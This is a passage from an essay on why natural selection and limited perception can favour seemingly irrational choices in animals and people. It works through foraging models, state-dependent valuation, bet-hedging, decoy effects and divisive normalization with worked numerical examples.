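*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) uses this kind of reasoning to show that a forager maximizing its rate of gain can violate both transitivity and IIA. According to a University of Bristol announcement, the result assumes that an animal's current options help predict the ones it is likely to have soon, and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle from the others. McNamara said that the effect of inferior options was foreseeable but that the intransitivity was the most exciting finding. Earlier models relied on changes in the animal's state, so this result is more general.

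A small made-up example contains everything necessary. There are three kinds of food:

| Item | Energy (e) | Handling time (h) | Energy per unit of handling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, small and quick | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| M, medium | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| L, large and slow | 7 | 4 | 1.75 |

Three environments each contain two of the foods. M is always available in environments that contain it. S and L, where present, are each available with probability 0.1 at each decision, independently of earlier decisions. If no food is available, or the forager rejects what is available, it waits for 1 unit of time.

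A forager that takes S whenever it appears, and M otherwise, gains 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.85 units of energy per decision. It spends 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9 units of time, so it gains 2.03 units of energy per unit of time. If it ate only M, it would gain 2.00. The best forager therefore chooses S over M.

**M and L.** Eating only M again gives a rate of 2.00. Taking L whenever it appears gives 4.3 / 2.2 = 1.95, because each L uses time in which the forager could have eaten two Ms. The best forager chooses M over L.

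**S and L.** Now neither food is on offer at 81 percent of decisions, and the forager waits. If it takes L when both are on offer, it gains 0.925 units of energy in 1.3 units of time per decision, a rate of 0.71, compared with 0.69 if it takes S. The best forager chooses L over S because it would probably spend the time it saved by eating S waiting for food.

The choices form a cycle, with S over M, M over L and L over S. The calculation does not depend on the forager's hunger, memory or abilities.

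The best policy also violates IIA when M is added to the environment that contains S and L. That policy is now to take S when it appears and M otherwise, which again gives a rate of 2.03. When all three foods are on offer, the forager should take S, although it took L when only S and L were available. M's presence changes the choice between S and L, even though the forager doesn't take M then, because M will be available as soon as the forager has finished with S.

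M beats L when the two are compared by themselves, so it is not a perfect decoy. A food that loses to both S and L can have the same effect. One example is D, which replaces M, is always on offer and gives 1.6 units of energy in 1 unit of time. A forager with only D and S should take S when it can, and one with only D and L should take L when it can. When all three occur together, choosing S over L gives a rate of 1.713 and choosing L over S gives 1.708. The best choice has again moved from L to S, though the difference is small. D has this effect because the forager can gain energy from it instead of waiting.

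In an example from the University of Bristol, a small property developer buys, renovates and sells one house at a time. House B might be the better purchase if A and B were the only houses for sale. But if A takes less time to renovate, a third house on the market could make A the better one to start with. Trimmer also suggested in BioEd Online that the results might apply to people choosing between savings schemes, some of which may not be available later.

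In the example of S, M and L, where eating one item does not affect what turns up next, both premises are essential. If every item took the same time to handle, they would all have the same opportunity cost, and the forager should take whichever gives the most energy. If today's options did not help predict tomorrow's, g would be the same whatever was on offer today, and the forager could again rank all the items on a single scale.

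McNamara and colleagues trace their violations to the chance that a current option will soon disappear or that a better one will soon reappear. The chance of disappearance can make a forager take the less valuable of two items even when both take equally long to handle. Suppose a berry gives 5 units of energy and an insect gives 3, and each takes 1 unit of time to eat. If the berry will stay but the insect is about to fly away, the forager should eat the insect first and then the berry, for a total of 8. Eating the berry first yields only 5. If both are about to disappear, it should take the berry. An observer who recorded only the first bite would see the forager's preference reverse for no visible reason.

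### Describing the options in full

In the example of S, M and L, the inconsistency vanishes once the options are fully described. The table gives e − g · h for each food at each environment's value of g.

| Environment | g | S | M | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and L | 0.71 | 1.79 | 2.58 | 4.15 |
| M and L | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| S and M, or all three | 2.03 | 0.47 | −0.05 | −1.11 |

The order of the three foods is L, M, S where g is 0.71, and S, M, L where g is 2.00 or 2.03. (M is still worth taking at −0.05 when nothing better is on offer, because waiting scores −2.03.) All three pairs happen to switch order at the same point, when g passes 1.5. Within any one environment each food has a single score, so the order is always transitive. The cycle appears only when an observer takes one choice from each environment and compares them as if they had all been made in the same one.

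Herbert Gintis, an economist then at the Santa Fe Institute, made this point in BioEd Online about the 2014 paper. He praised the work but saw "nothing anomalous or even surprising" in its results, because there are really more than three options. L in a place where M is always available is a different option from L in a place where M never appears, and a modeller who leaves out the probabilities that options appear and disappear will find violations that aren't there. Huneman and Martens reach a similar conclusion about the wider literature. They argue that when selection seems to favour a violation, either the animal has not violated any axiom or the situation had no adaptive solution.

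The insurance cycle also disappears when each option is described together with its backup. Hunting A today with C in reserve gives the predator a 93 percent chance of survival, while hunting A today with B in reserve gives it 78 percent, so these are different options. Described this way, the plans form a single ranking from best to worst, and the predator always chooses the best one available.

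Gintis is right that these foragers are coherent when each option is described in full. But an observer who records only the options present and the animal's choice cannot see that coherence. Redescription needs limits here too, and the models provide them by predicting exactly where a preference should change. A forager should switch from L to S when g rises above 1.5, and one that kept choosing L at a g of 2.00 would lose the equivalent of 1.5 units of energy each time. Anyone who can measure energy, handling time and availability can therefore tell when the animal makes a mistake.

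The models also predict that choices will depend on how an experiment is designed. If researchers set up the three environments separately, with foods appearing as often as they do in the example, the best forager should show the cycle. If they instead shuffle the three pairs within a single session, with each trial starting as soon as the animal finishes the last, all the choices share one value of g. The best policy then takes S, M and S from the three pairs, gaining 9 units of energy in 4 units of time for a g of 2.25, and the choices are transitive. If the researchers add a pause of 5 units of time after every trial, g falls to 0.72 and the animal should prefer L to M and M to S. This order is reversed but still transitive. If an animal understood the schedule and still produced a cycle in a shuffled session, the cycle would need some other explanation.

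Tanya Latty, a behavioural ecologist who has observed IIA violations in a slime mould's food choices, offered one explanation in BioEd Online. Wild foragers rarely have all their options in front of them at once, so they usually decide whether to spend time on the item at hand or keep looking. When an animal does face two items at once, it may apply a rule that evolved for meeting items one at a time. Latty suggested training animals on foods that differ in how likely they are to disappear and reappear.

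### What a trader could gain

A money pump would fail against a forager in an environment with all three foods. The forager will swap L for M and M for S, since each swap moves it up the same ranking, but it will refuse to swap S for L. It would make that last swap only if g were below 1.5, which it isn't in this environment.

A trader who could add and remove M might seem able to get around this. Suppose M is absent and the forager is about to eat an S. It would give up as much as 2.4 units of energy to have an L instead. The trader makes the swap and then brings in M. The forager would now do better to leave L and eat M, but it would give up to about 0.5 units to have its S back. The trader takes that energy too, removes M and starts again, having collected 2.9 units.

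If M stays for a while, however, the forager benefits. Its rate of gain rises from 0.71 to 2.03, so it recovers the 2.9 units in a little over 2 units of time. The trader profits only by taking M away almost at once. A forager that knew this would not treat M as a lasting part of its environment, so g would stay low and it would refuse to pay for the S. It loses only if it wrongly expects M to stay, and even a perfectly coherent agent can lose money because of a false belief.

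The same goes for the predator in the regularity example. If it hunts A because C seems available as a backup, and C then leaves, its total risk of death is 24 percent instead of 0.34 percent. If it had known that C was about to leave, it would have hunted C immediately.

An animal following an evolved rule may not adjust its expectations in this way. Natural selection might produce an animal that treats its current options as likely to remain, because they usually did where its ancestors lived. Fawcett and colleagues note that in a typical laboratory test of choice, the current options do not predict the later ones, but the animal may respond as if they did. Such an animal really would lose food, and a trader who kept adding and removing M could exploit it as long as it did not learn.

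## Choosing when conditions are uncertain or changing

The best foragers in these models already knew how their world worked, including which foods would probably still be available at the next decision. Real animals have to learn this from experience, so two animals with the same options and reserves may have good reason to choose differently if their pasts differ.

### A world with two conditions

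Fawcett and colleagues set out the simplest model of a changing world, in which conditions are always one of two kinds, such as rich or poor. Each day, a rich spell ends with fixed probability cR and a poor spell with fixed probability cP. The average length of a spell in days is 1 divided by its daily probability of ending, so if cR is 0.1 and cP is 0.2, rich spells last 10 days on average and poor spells last 5.

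With these figures, tomorrow will be rich with probability 0.9 if today is rich and 0.2 if today is poor. The difference, 0.7, equals 1 − cR − cP. When this number is above zero, conditions tend to resemble those of the recent past, which is called autocorrelation. If cR and cP add up to 1, today's conditions don't help predict tomorrow's. With the figures here, today's conditions help less in predicting days further ahead. The probability of a rich day is 0.72 five days after a rich day and 0.55 five days after a poor one, and in the long run both settle at two thirds.

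An animal that can see today's conditions and knows both probabilities does not need older memories. But often it cannot see the conditions directly, because a bad morning can also happen in a rich spell. Its hunger is then a clue. Suppose a third of all days are poor, and the animal is hungry on 60 percent of poor days and 20 percent of rich ones. If it is hungry today, the chance that today is a poor day rises from a third to 60 percent.

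An animal may also know the current conditions but not how long they usually last, and a longer memory then helps it guess. Theorists have used conditions that animals can't observe directly to explain why animals prefer foods they once ate when hungry, and uncertainty about how quickly conditions change to explain why animals react so strongly when rewards shrink.

### Foods met in hungrier times

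Marsh, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik (2004), in *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings*, trained twelve starlings to peck two coloured keys for food. The birds used one key when hungry and the other after eating. The keys gave identical rewards, and the birds had equal experience of each. When the two keys later appeared together, the birds preferred the one they had used when hungry.

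This differs from the direct effect of hunger on choice. In *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2005) note that starlings in earlier work had the same preference whether they were hungry or full when they chose. They then measured how much extra delay the birds would accept for the option they had met when hungry. The key met after eating always delivered food after 10 seconds, while the key met when hungry took 10, 12.5, 15 or 17.5 seconds, depending on the treatment. At equal delays the birds strongly preferred the "hungry" key. The preference weakened as that key's delay increased, and disappeared at 17.5 seconds. The birds had not misremembered the delays. If a reward's value is inversely proportional to the delay, meeting a key when hungry had made it worth about 75 percent more to them.

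Extra work can have the same effect as hunger. *Modeling the Violation of Reward Maximization and Invariance in Reinforcement Schedules* describes an experiment in which starlings made either sixteen or four one-metre flights for identical rewards. They later preferred the signal paired with sixteen flights.

Pompilio, Kacelnik and Behmer also found the bias in desert locusts. *Locust research could tell us why Elvis preferred peanut butter sandwiches* (2006) reports that the researchers gave the insects peppermint-flavoured grass when they were hungry and lemon-flavoured grass when they were less hungry, and the locusts later preferred peppermint. When the researchers swapped the treatments, the preference reversed, so a liking for peppermint alone could not explain the result. Kacelnik called the mechanism state-dependent valuation, because what an animal learns about a food depends on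 its condition at the time. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* lists other animals that show the bias, including pigeons and fish. Since locusts are only distantly related to all of these, the bias may have evolved more than once because it solves a common problem.

### Why selection might favour the bias

Suppose an animal cannot tell whether conditions are rich or poor, and each holds half the time. It can eat one of two foods.

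| | Food X | Food Y |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per visit in rich conditions | 6 | 4 |
| Energy per visit in poor conditions | 1 | 2 |
| Average energy | 3.5 | 3 |
| Average benefit, if energy is worth four times as much in poor conditions | 5 | 6 |

An animal that remembers only the average energy from each food will choose X. One that gives each meal more weight when it is hungry will choose Y, which does more for its survival. In a laboratory where two keys give identical food, this second animal will favour the key it used when hungry, although it gains nothing by doing so.

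In 2012, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston simulated a world where conditions changed slowly, the animals could not observe them, and the better option in rich conditions was the worse one in poor conditions. Fawcett and colleagues explain that selection in such a world favours animals that learn more from food when their reserves are low, because low reserves suggest poor conditions, when a wrong choice does the most harm.

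Halpern and Seeman (2016), in *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?*, describe an arguably much simpler mechanism, based on limited computation, that does better than state-dependent learning in the same simulated world. The simulation therefore shows that state-dependent learning can beat learning that ignores hunger, but not that it is the best rule available.

The made-up example has a similar gap. An animal that kept a separate memory of each food for each level of hunger could eat X when full and Y when hungry. If hunger were a perfect guide to conditions, the animal's average benefit would be 7. State-dependent valuation may be a substitute that needs less memory, which would explain why the starlings' preference did not depend on how hungry they were when tested.

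Adding present hunger to the description of the options helped explain the choices of the bird at dusk, but it does not help here because this bird's choices already fit a stable ranking of the two keys. That ranking conflicts with one based on food and delay, which would put the faster key first. An observer can account for the choices by describing one option as "the key met when hungry". This description passes the practical check because it is measurable and predicts that swapping the training will swap the preference. But it fails Gustafsson's stricter test because, in the laboratory, the bird has no reason to care which key it met when hungry last month.

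A seller could exploit the bias by introducing a slow food to hungry birds and a fast one to full birds. If the slow food took 15 seconds to arrive, a bird that chose it would wait 5 seconds longer for the same meal. To get the bird to give something up for a swap in each direction, the seller would have to retrain it between swaps, starving it before introducing one food and feeding it well before introducing the other.

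An animal's past choices, as well as its hunger, can reverse a preference. Kuo and Chiao (2020), in *Learned valuation during forage decision-making in cuttlefish*, found that cuttlefish normally prefer two shrimps to one. After six rounds in which they chose one shrimp over none and received a small reward, they chose one shrimp over two significantly more often. Fullness was not the cause, because cuttlefish that had eaten six small shrimps without making those choices still preferred two.

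### Reacting to a change for the worse

In 1928 a psychologist named Elliott trained rats to run a maze for bran mash, then switched them to sunflower seeds, which they liked less. *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality* reports that the rats not only slowed down but ran more slowly than rats that had always received seeds. Crespi later got the same result by reducing the amount of food at the end of a runway. Psychologists call this a successive negative contrast effect. It seems irrational because both groups were running for the same reward.

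The University of Bristol's *Why animals compare the present with the past* describes a 2013 model by McNamara, Fawcett and Houston in which the slower rats are behaving sensibly. An animal used to rich conditions treats a bad day as a "blip" and saves its effort until things improve, while one used to poor conditions expects them to continue and has to keep working.

A made-up example shows how large the difference can be. An animal can see whether today is rich or poor, but does not know which of two worlds it lives in. In the kinder world, rich spells last 20 days on average and poor ones 2. In the harsher world, rich spells last 2 days on average and poor ones 20. The animal starts out thinking the two worlds are equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by how much more likely its observations are in one world than in the other.

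| Experience so far | Chance of living in the kinder world | Chance that tomorrow is rich | Chance that the next three days are all poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rich days, then a poor one | 97% | 49% | 15% |
| Eleven poor days | 0.2% | 5% | 86% |

Suppose two animals face the same poor day, each with three days of reserves, and foraging is dangerous. The one used to rich conditions should probably rest, and the one used to poor conditions should forage. An animal used to poor conditions should also work especially hard on a sudden rich day, because the chance may not last.

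The evidence for this reverse effect is less consistent. The University of Bristol reports that laboratory studies have found it in a range of animals, but *Positive and negative incentive contrasts lead to relative value perception in ants* notes that it has often been hard to demonstrate. This may be because others cannot outrun animals that already run at full speed for a large reward, and because some animals are wary of unfamiliar food even when it is better.

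Negative contrast is common in mammals but inconsistent in other animals. *A reappraisal of successive negative contrast in two populations of domestic dogs* lists starlings as the exception among the other vertebrates tested, since pigeons, toads, turtles and goldfish did not show the effect. Fawcett and colleagues suggest that such biases should be strongest in species whose food supply fluctuates, such as nectar feeders, and weaker in grazing animals. Sheep do show negative contrast, but the prediction concerns the strength of the effect, so this finding neither supports nor refutes it. A more direct test, which Fawcett and colleagues propose, would be to raise groups of the same species under different rates of change and compare their contrast effects.

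The main alternative explanation, Amsel's frustration theory, attributes the slowdown to an unpleasant emotional state caused by a reward that is smaller than expected. The two accounts are compatible, since frustration could be what makes an animal save effort during a temporary drop in rewards.

If the 2013 model is right, the inconsistency disappears once the options include what the animal has learned. Running now when better times are probably coming is a different option from running now when they probably aren't. Classical theory allows this, because it lets choices depend on what an animal knows about the present, which it learned from the past. An experimenter who permanently lowers the reward can still make the animal lose food, but only while it expects a recovery. In the made-up example, ten more poor days would cut the first animal's confidence that it lives in the kinder world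 from 97 to 5 percent. An animal that kept slacking long after that would be following a poor rule.

### Good rules in the wrong place

Like typical laboratory tests of choice, standard contrast experiments remove the link between present and future conditions that an evolved rule relies on. Fawcett and colleagues give the same explanation for the "hot hand" fallacy, the belief that a run of success will continue in a game of pure chance. Most natural resources come in clumps, so someone who has just found a berry is right to expect another nearby, but each spin of a roulette wheel is independent of the last.

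Houston and colleagues illustrate the problem with the matching law, which the psychologist Richard Herrnstein formulated. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff* gives it as

Bx / (Bx + By) = Rx / (Rx + Ry)

where Bx and By are the rates at which an animal chooses options x and y, and Rx and Ry are the rates at which it gets rewards from them. An animal that gets a fifth of its food from one patch should make a fifth of its visits there. Researchers long debated whether animals follow this law instead of maximizing their gains.

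In many experiments the two are nearly equivalent, because a reward becomes available after some time and then stays available until the animal collects it. Suppose two flowers, X and Y, can each hold one drop of nectar, and a bee can visit one of them at each step. When empty, X refills with probability 0.2 per step and Y with probability 0.05.

| Policy | Share of visits to Y | Share of nectar from Y | Drops per visit |
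|---|---|---|---|
| Always visit X | 0% | 0% | 0.200 |
| Visit Y every tenth time | 10% | 17% | 0.236 |
| Visit Y every sixth time | 17% | 19% | 0.237 |
| Visit Y every second time | 50% | 21% | 0.229 |

Among the policies that visit both flowers, the best is also the closest to matching. Occasional visits to the poorer flower help because a drop has probably built up there, while a drop in X will still be there at the next step.

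A simple learning rule, which psychologists call melioration, can produce this behaviour. The bee compares what it has been getting per visit from each flower and shifts towards the better one. The more it visits X, the less each visit to X yields, so it stops shifting when the two flowers yield about the same per visit. If drops did not remain until collected, and each visit yielded a drop with probability 0.2 at X and 0.05 at the other flower, the same rule would lead the bee to visit only X, which would again be best.

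Melioration fails when choosing an option reduces later rewards and the comparison leaves out that reduction. Let s be the share of recent choices that went to X, and suppose X yields 7 − 5s and Y yields 5 − 5s. X yields 2 more than Y at every value of s, so melioration leads to choosing X every time, which yields 2 per choice. Always choosing Y would yield 5 per choice, because each choice of X lowers what both options yield later.

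People fall into traps of this kind too. In *Melioration as rational choice*, Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013) gave participants a sequential task known to produce melioration, and most failed to find the best strategy. The researchers calculated that an unbiased learner who didn't know how the task worked would also meliorate. On this analysis, the participants drew reasonable inferences from the evidence they had, and erred because they had not yet learned how the task worked.

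Describing the task in full lets the agent see what it has missed, but doesn't make always choosing X the best policy. Whoever designs the payoffs can keep the difference of 3 per choice until the agent notices that its own choices are lowering those payoffs.

### When a bad year strikes everyone

Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, show that selection can favour inconsistent choices even when the odds never change and individuals, unlike the animals discussed so far, have nothing to learn.

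In one example, each animal lives for one generation and nests either in a valley or on a plateau. Each year has a 75% chance of being sunny and is otherwise rainy. In a sunny year, each valley nest produces 3 offspring and each plateau nest produces none. In a rainy year, the valley floods and its nests produce none, while each plateau nest produces 3. A valley nest therefore produces an average of 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 offspring and a plateau nest 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so it seems every animal should nest in the valley.

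But the weather is the same for everyone. Suppose the members of a lineage inherit a tendency to choose the valley with probability f. In a large lineage, a share f of the nests will be there, so a sunny year multiplies the population by 3f and a rainy year multiplies it by 3(1 − f). After T generations, about three quarters of them sunny, a lineage that began with N animals has about

N × (3f)^(0.75T) × (3(1 − f))^(0.25T)

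members. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The average growth of the logarithm per generation is

0.75 · log(3f) + 0.25 · log(3(1 − f))

The lineage that maximizes this average logarithm eventually outgrows all others. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.75 / f = 0.25 / (1 − f), so the best f is 0.75. This is probability matching, in which the animal chooses each option as often as that option is right.

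Brennan and Lo simulated five lineages that each began with 10 animals. The second and third columns follow from the formulas.

| Probability of choosing the valley | Average offspring | Long-run growth per generation | Simulated population after 25 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.05 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 61,131 |
| 0.75 | 1.88 | 1.71 | 173,996,290 |
| 0.90 | 2.10 | 1.56 | 7,203,495 |
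| 1.00 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |

After 13 sunny generations, the lineage that always chose the valley had almost 16 million members, while the probability-matching lineage had 31,149. Then it rained, and the larger lineage died out. Always choosing the valley does produce 2.25 offspring on average, but over 20 generations the lineage's expected size comes entirely from the 0.3 percent chance that it never rains.

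Hedging is worthwhile only when the nests share the same risk. If each nest instead had its own independent weather, about three quarters of valley nests would succeed every year. The lineage that always chose the valley would then grow by a factor of 2.25 per generation and outgrow the lineages that hedged.

For exact matching to be the best strategy, the wrong choice must also be disastrous. Suppose the right choice yields 2 offspring, the wrong one yields 1, and one option is right 70 percent of the time. Always choosing that option gives long-run growth of 1.62, compared with 1.57 for matching.

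For an animal that cares only about its own brood, choosing the plateau is a mistake. For the lineage, the weighted coin toss is coherent because it maximizes the average of a fixed quantity, the logarithm of growth. This redescription counts the lineage's interests instead of the animal's, which is a bigger change than adding hunger or the date to the description of a food. It is still testable, because it predicts hedging where risk is shared and none where risk is independent. An outsider could not exploit such a lineage by betting against it in its home environment, since a lineage with fewer plateau nests would grow more slowly.

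### Optimism and pessimism

Shared risk can also make animals behave as though conditions were worse or better than they are. Fawcett and colleagues describe a population spread over patches that are good in some generations and poor in others. If offspring rarely leave their patch, a single poor generation can wipe out a lineage, so selection favours behaviour suited to poor conditions. If many offspring disperse and good patches tend to stay good, a lineage can multiply in the good patches for several generations. Its long-run success then depends mainly on how well it does in those patches, so selection favours behaviour suited to good conditions.

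A different kind of optimism can arise within one lifetime. Suppose an animal must survive 100 days to breed, and predators are equally likely to be scarce or common. A bold animal has a daily risk of death of 0.1 percent when predators are scarce and 10 percent when they are common. For a cautious animal, which hides more and eats less, the risks are 0.2 and 5 percent.

| Survival | Bold | Cautious |
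|---|---|---|
| One day | 94.95% | 97.4% |
| 100 days, with predator numbers changing at random each day | 0.6% | 7.2% |
| 100 days, with predator numbers the same throughout | 45% | 41% |

When predator numbers never change, an animal surrounded by predators will almost certainly die whatever it does. Its behaviour matters only if predators are scarce, so it should act as if they are. An observer who measures survival one day at a time will think the animal is overconfident, even though its belief about the odds can be accurate. The apparent bias disappears if the observer measures survival to breeding instead. An experiment that exposed the animal to predators for a single day would test the rule outside the conditions in which it works well.

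### Probability matching in people

When people guess the outcomes of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, many guess heads on about 70 percent of tosses. They are right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time, but would be right 70 percent of the time if they always guessed heads. In *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, Sakai and Fukai (2008) distinguish this behavior from following the matching law. Always guessing heads satisfies the law, because all of a person's choices and all of their rewards then come from the same option.

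*To maximize or randomize?* (Lo, Marlowe and Zhang, 2021) tested Brennan and Lo's model with a similar game. Each of 82 volunteers guessed 200 times which of two film stars would appear on a screen. One star appeared 70 percent of the time, at random. A correct guess earned 2 virtual dollars in all four versions of the game, while a wrong guess earned nothing in two versions and 1 dollar in the other two. Always guessing the more common face earned the most in every version. But if the payoffs were offspring and the risk were shared, selection in the model would favour matching when a wrong guess earned nothing, and always guessing the more common face when it earned 1.

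The participants did randomize more when a wrong guess earned nothing, and the difference held after the researchers controlled for many personal characteristics. Ordinary incentives would lead them to randomize less, because matching costs $0.24 per round in that version and $0.12 in the other. This makes the result more impressive than probability matching alone, which earlier studies had reported many times.

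The study does not establish why people randomize. Participants randomized more if they thought they had found a pattern, although there was none, or if they had taken classes in probability or statistics. Their comments suggested that some were trying to beat the game. A player who gets nothing for a wrong guess has more to gain from finding a pattern, so a search for patterns could also explain the difference between versions of the game.

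The two explanations have different implications for redescription. A player who mistakenly sees a pattern makes guesses that are sensible given that belief. A player with an inherited habit of hedging uses it where it has no purpose, because the risks in the game are independent and nobody's lineage depends on the result. A casino could exploit either player. If it charged 1.20 dollars a round for the version with no reward for wrong guesses, it would make an average of 4 cents a round from someone who matched, but lose an average of 20 cents a round to someone who always guessed the more common face.

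## Choosing with noisy perception and limited computation

An animal that knows its surroundings well can still misjudge the food in front of it, because its senses are imprecise and its nerve cells respond slightly differently to the same thing each time. Careful comparison also takes time and energy. We would expect these limits to make choices erratic, but they can also give an animal good reason to let an inferior third option influence its choice between the other two.

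### A decoy that carries information

Suppose a forager must choose between fruits A and B. Each is worth between 0 and 4 units, with every value equally likely. The forager's comparison identifies the better fruit 60 percent of the time, however much their values differ. If the comparison favours A, the forager should take A.

Suppose the forager also sees a third fruit, D, whose value comes from the same range. D is the same kind of fruit as B but smaller, so the forager can tell that B is better than D. It cannot compare D with A. The three fruits can be ranked in six equally likely orders, and B is above D in three of them. B is also above A in two of those three, so seeing D raises the chance that B is better than A from a half to two thirds. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) uses this argument to show that a third option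 can be informative even if nobody would choose it.

The forager still has to weigh this against its own comparison, which favoured A. The comparison had a 60 percent chance of favouring A if A is better and a 40 percent chance if B is better. The best of three such fruits is worth 3 units on average, the middle one 2 and the worst 1.

| Order, best to worst | Weight | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
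| B, A, D | 0.4 | 2 | 3 |
| B, D, A | 0.4 | 1 | 3 |
| A, B, D | 0.6 | 3 | 2 |
| Weighted average | | 2.14 | 2.57 |

The forager should now take B. Its preference has reversed because of a fruit it doesn't want, which violates IIA. With such a decoy present, a forager that always takes the fruit that beats the decoy averages 2.67 units, while one that ignores the decoy and trusts its own comparison averages 2.47.

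This advantage depends on the comparison being poor. If the comparison were right 75 percent of the time, the two policies would do equally well, and a forager with a more accurate comparison should rely on it.

### Combining two noisy observations

Howes and colleagues built a fuller model around an experiment in which Douglas Wedell asked people to choose between gambles. One gamble might offer an 83 percent chance of $12 and another a 67 percent chance of $15, making both worth about $10 on average. The decoy offered a lower chance of a smaller prize than one of these gambles. It was either a 78 percent chance of $10, which is worse than the first, or a 62 percent chance of $13, which is worse than the second. In about 20 percent of cases, people switched between the two main gambles to choose whichever one was better than the decoy in both respects.

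The chooser in the model goes through four steps:

1. It estimates the expected value of each gamble by multiplying the probability by the prize, but a random error creeps into each result.
2. It separately compares the gambles one feature at a time, noting whether each probability and each prize is higher than, lower than or about the same as the others. It sometimes gets these comparisons wrong too.
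3. It works out what each gamble is worth on average across all the sets of gambles that could have produced these observations, giving more weight to sets that it is more likely to meet.
4. It picks the gamble with the highest average.

In symbols, it chooses the gamble i that maximizes

E(pᵢ · vᵢ | M, R)

where p is the probability, v the prize, M the set of noisy estimates and R the set of noisy comparisons. Howes and colleagues found these averages by brute force, simulating at least a billion sets of gambles.

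The comparisons are useful because their errors are partly independent of the errors in the estimates. When the estimates were exact, the model produced no reversals. Reversals became more common as the estimates got noisier and less common as the comparisons got noisier. In randomly generated gambles with noisy estimates, a chooser that used both the estimates and the comparisons earned more than one that used only the estimates.

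After Howes and colleagues adjusted three parameters, the model came within about 1.2 percentage points of the rates at which Wedell's participants reversed their preferences and chose decoys. In a control condition, the decoy's prize was smaller than both of the others, so it did not favour either gamble, and neither the participants nor the model showed a decoy effect.

The chooser in this model always wants as much money as possible on average. Its choices are consistent if we describe the options as "B, after seeing it beat D" and "B, with no such evidence". This description also predicts that the reversals should stop when the chooser can calculate accurately.

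The model is less accurate for "phantom" decoys, which are better than one of the available options but are themselves unavailable. It predicts that a phantom will make people avoid the option it beats. One study of gambles found this, but a study of consumer choices mostly found the opposite. Of the 262 participants in the consumer study, 79 consistently favoured the option the phantom beat and only 27 consistently avoided it.

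A reversal also helps only if gambles of this kind often differ in value outside the laboratory. Wedell's two main gambles were worth almost the same, so participants gained almost nothing by switching between them. If large prizes always came with correspondingly low probabilities, every gamble would be worth the same and the decoy would provide no information about which to choose. In the simulations, the effect weakened sharply once the correlation between prize and probability fell below about −0.9.

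### The price of precision

Howes and colleagues took the amount of noise as given. A brain might be able to reduce it, but at a cost. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016), in *Rational Imprecision*, model a chooser that balances the benefit of fewer mistakes against the cost of avoiding them. They measure randomness by Shannon entropy, which for choice probabilities p is

H = −Σ p · ln p

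Entropy (H) is highest when the chooser picks at random and zero when it always picks the same option. The model penalizes the chooser by F × (Hmax − H), where Hmax is the entropy of a random choice and F is the penalty per unit of entropy reduction. Steverson and colleagues justify this penalty with the physical principle that any reduction in entropy requires energy.

Suppose two foods are worth 10 and 5 units and F is 2.

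| Policy | Chance of choosing the better food | Average value | Cost of precision | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 50% | 7.50 | 0 | 7.50 |
| Make the best trade-off | 92.4% | 9.62 | 0.85 | 8.77 |
| Never make a mistake | 100% | 10.00 | 1.39 | 8.61 |

The best policy chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(v/F), where v is the option's value. It makes a mistake about once in 13 choices because avoiding the last few mistakes would lose more than it gained.

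So far this explains why choices vary, but not why a decoy would affect them. If F is the same for every menu, the ratio of A choices to B choices is always e^((10 − 5)/2), or about 12, regardless of the other options, as the constant-ratio rule requires. The menu can change this ratio only if precision is harder to achieve on some menus than on others.

### Coding value relative to other options

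One possible reason comes from neuroscience. A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate or faster than a few hundred times a second, and each spike uses energy. Suppose a neuron can fire up to 100 times a second. If it must represent values from 0 to 1,000 on a fixed scale, foods worth 10 and 12 will produce firing rates that differ by only 0.2 spikes a second. If the scale narrows to 0 to 20, the rates will differ by 10 spikes a second, making the foods much easier to tell apart.

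According to the efficient coding hypothesis, nervous systems adapt in this way to carry as much information as possible with each spike. Researchers first developed the idea for the senses, and Louie and Glimcher (2012) applied it to how the brain encodes value. In *Efficiently irrational*, Glimcher argues that many inconsistencies in human choice are by-products of efficient coding. On this view, the brain could choose more consistently, but the extra precision might use more energy than it was worth.

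Divisive normalization is the leading proposal for how neurons do this. The signal for option i is

vᵢ / (σ + w · Σ vⱼ)

where the sum runs over every option on offer, σ is a constant and w sets how strongly the options suppress one another. Experiments on monkeys found that this formula describes the activity of value-coding neurons well. Steverson and colleagues show that dividing values in this way and then adding a certain kind of random error gives the same behaviour as the costly-precision model, with the divisor playing the role of F.

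In the earlier example, the foods are worth 10 and 5 units, with σ = 0.5 and w = 0.1, so the divisor is 0.5 + 0.1 × 15 = 2. Adding a food C worth 4 units raises the divisor to 2.4.

| | A (worth 10) | B (worth 5) | C (worth 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal with two options | 5.00 | 2.50 | – |
| Share of choices | 92.4% | 7.6% | – |
| Signal with three options | 4.17 | 2.08 | 1.67 |
| Share of choices | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |

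C has shrunk the gap between the signals for A and B, so the same amount of random error causes more mistakes. The ratio of A choices to B choices falls from about 12 to 8, which violates the constant-ratio rule. B's share also rises, which violates regularity.

A remains the favourite, however. Dividing every value by the same number cannot change their order, so this form of normalization never reverses a preference and breaks IIA only in the strict probabilistic sense. It also cannot produce cycles of majority choices, which a review of experiments cited by Steverson and colleagues found to be rare.

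Their theorem allows F to take any positive value for each menu. The entropy cost therefore explains why making some mistakes can be optimal, but the effect of C comes entirely from the assumption that F rises with the values on offer. That assumption needs a separate justification based on what neurons can do.

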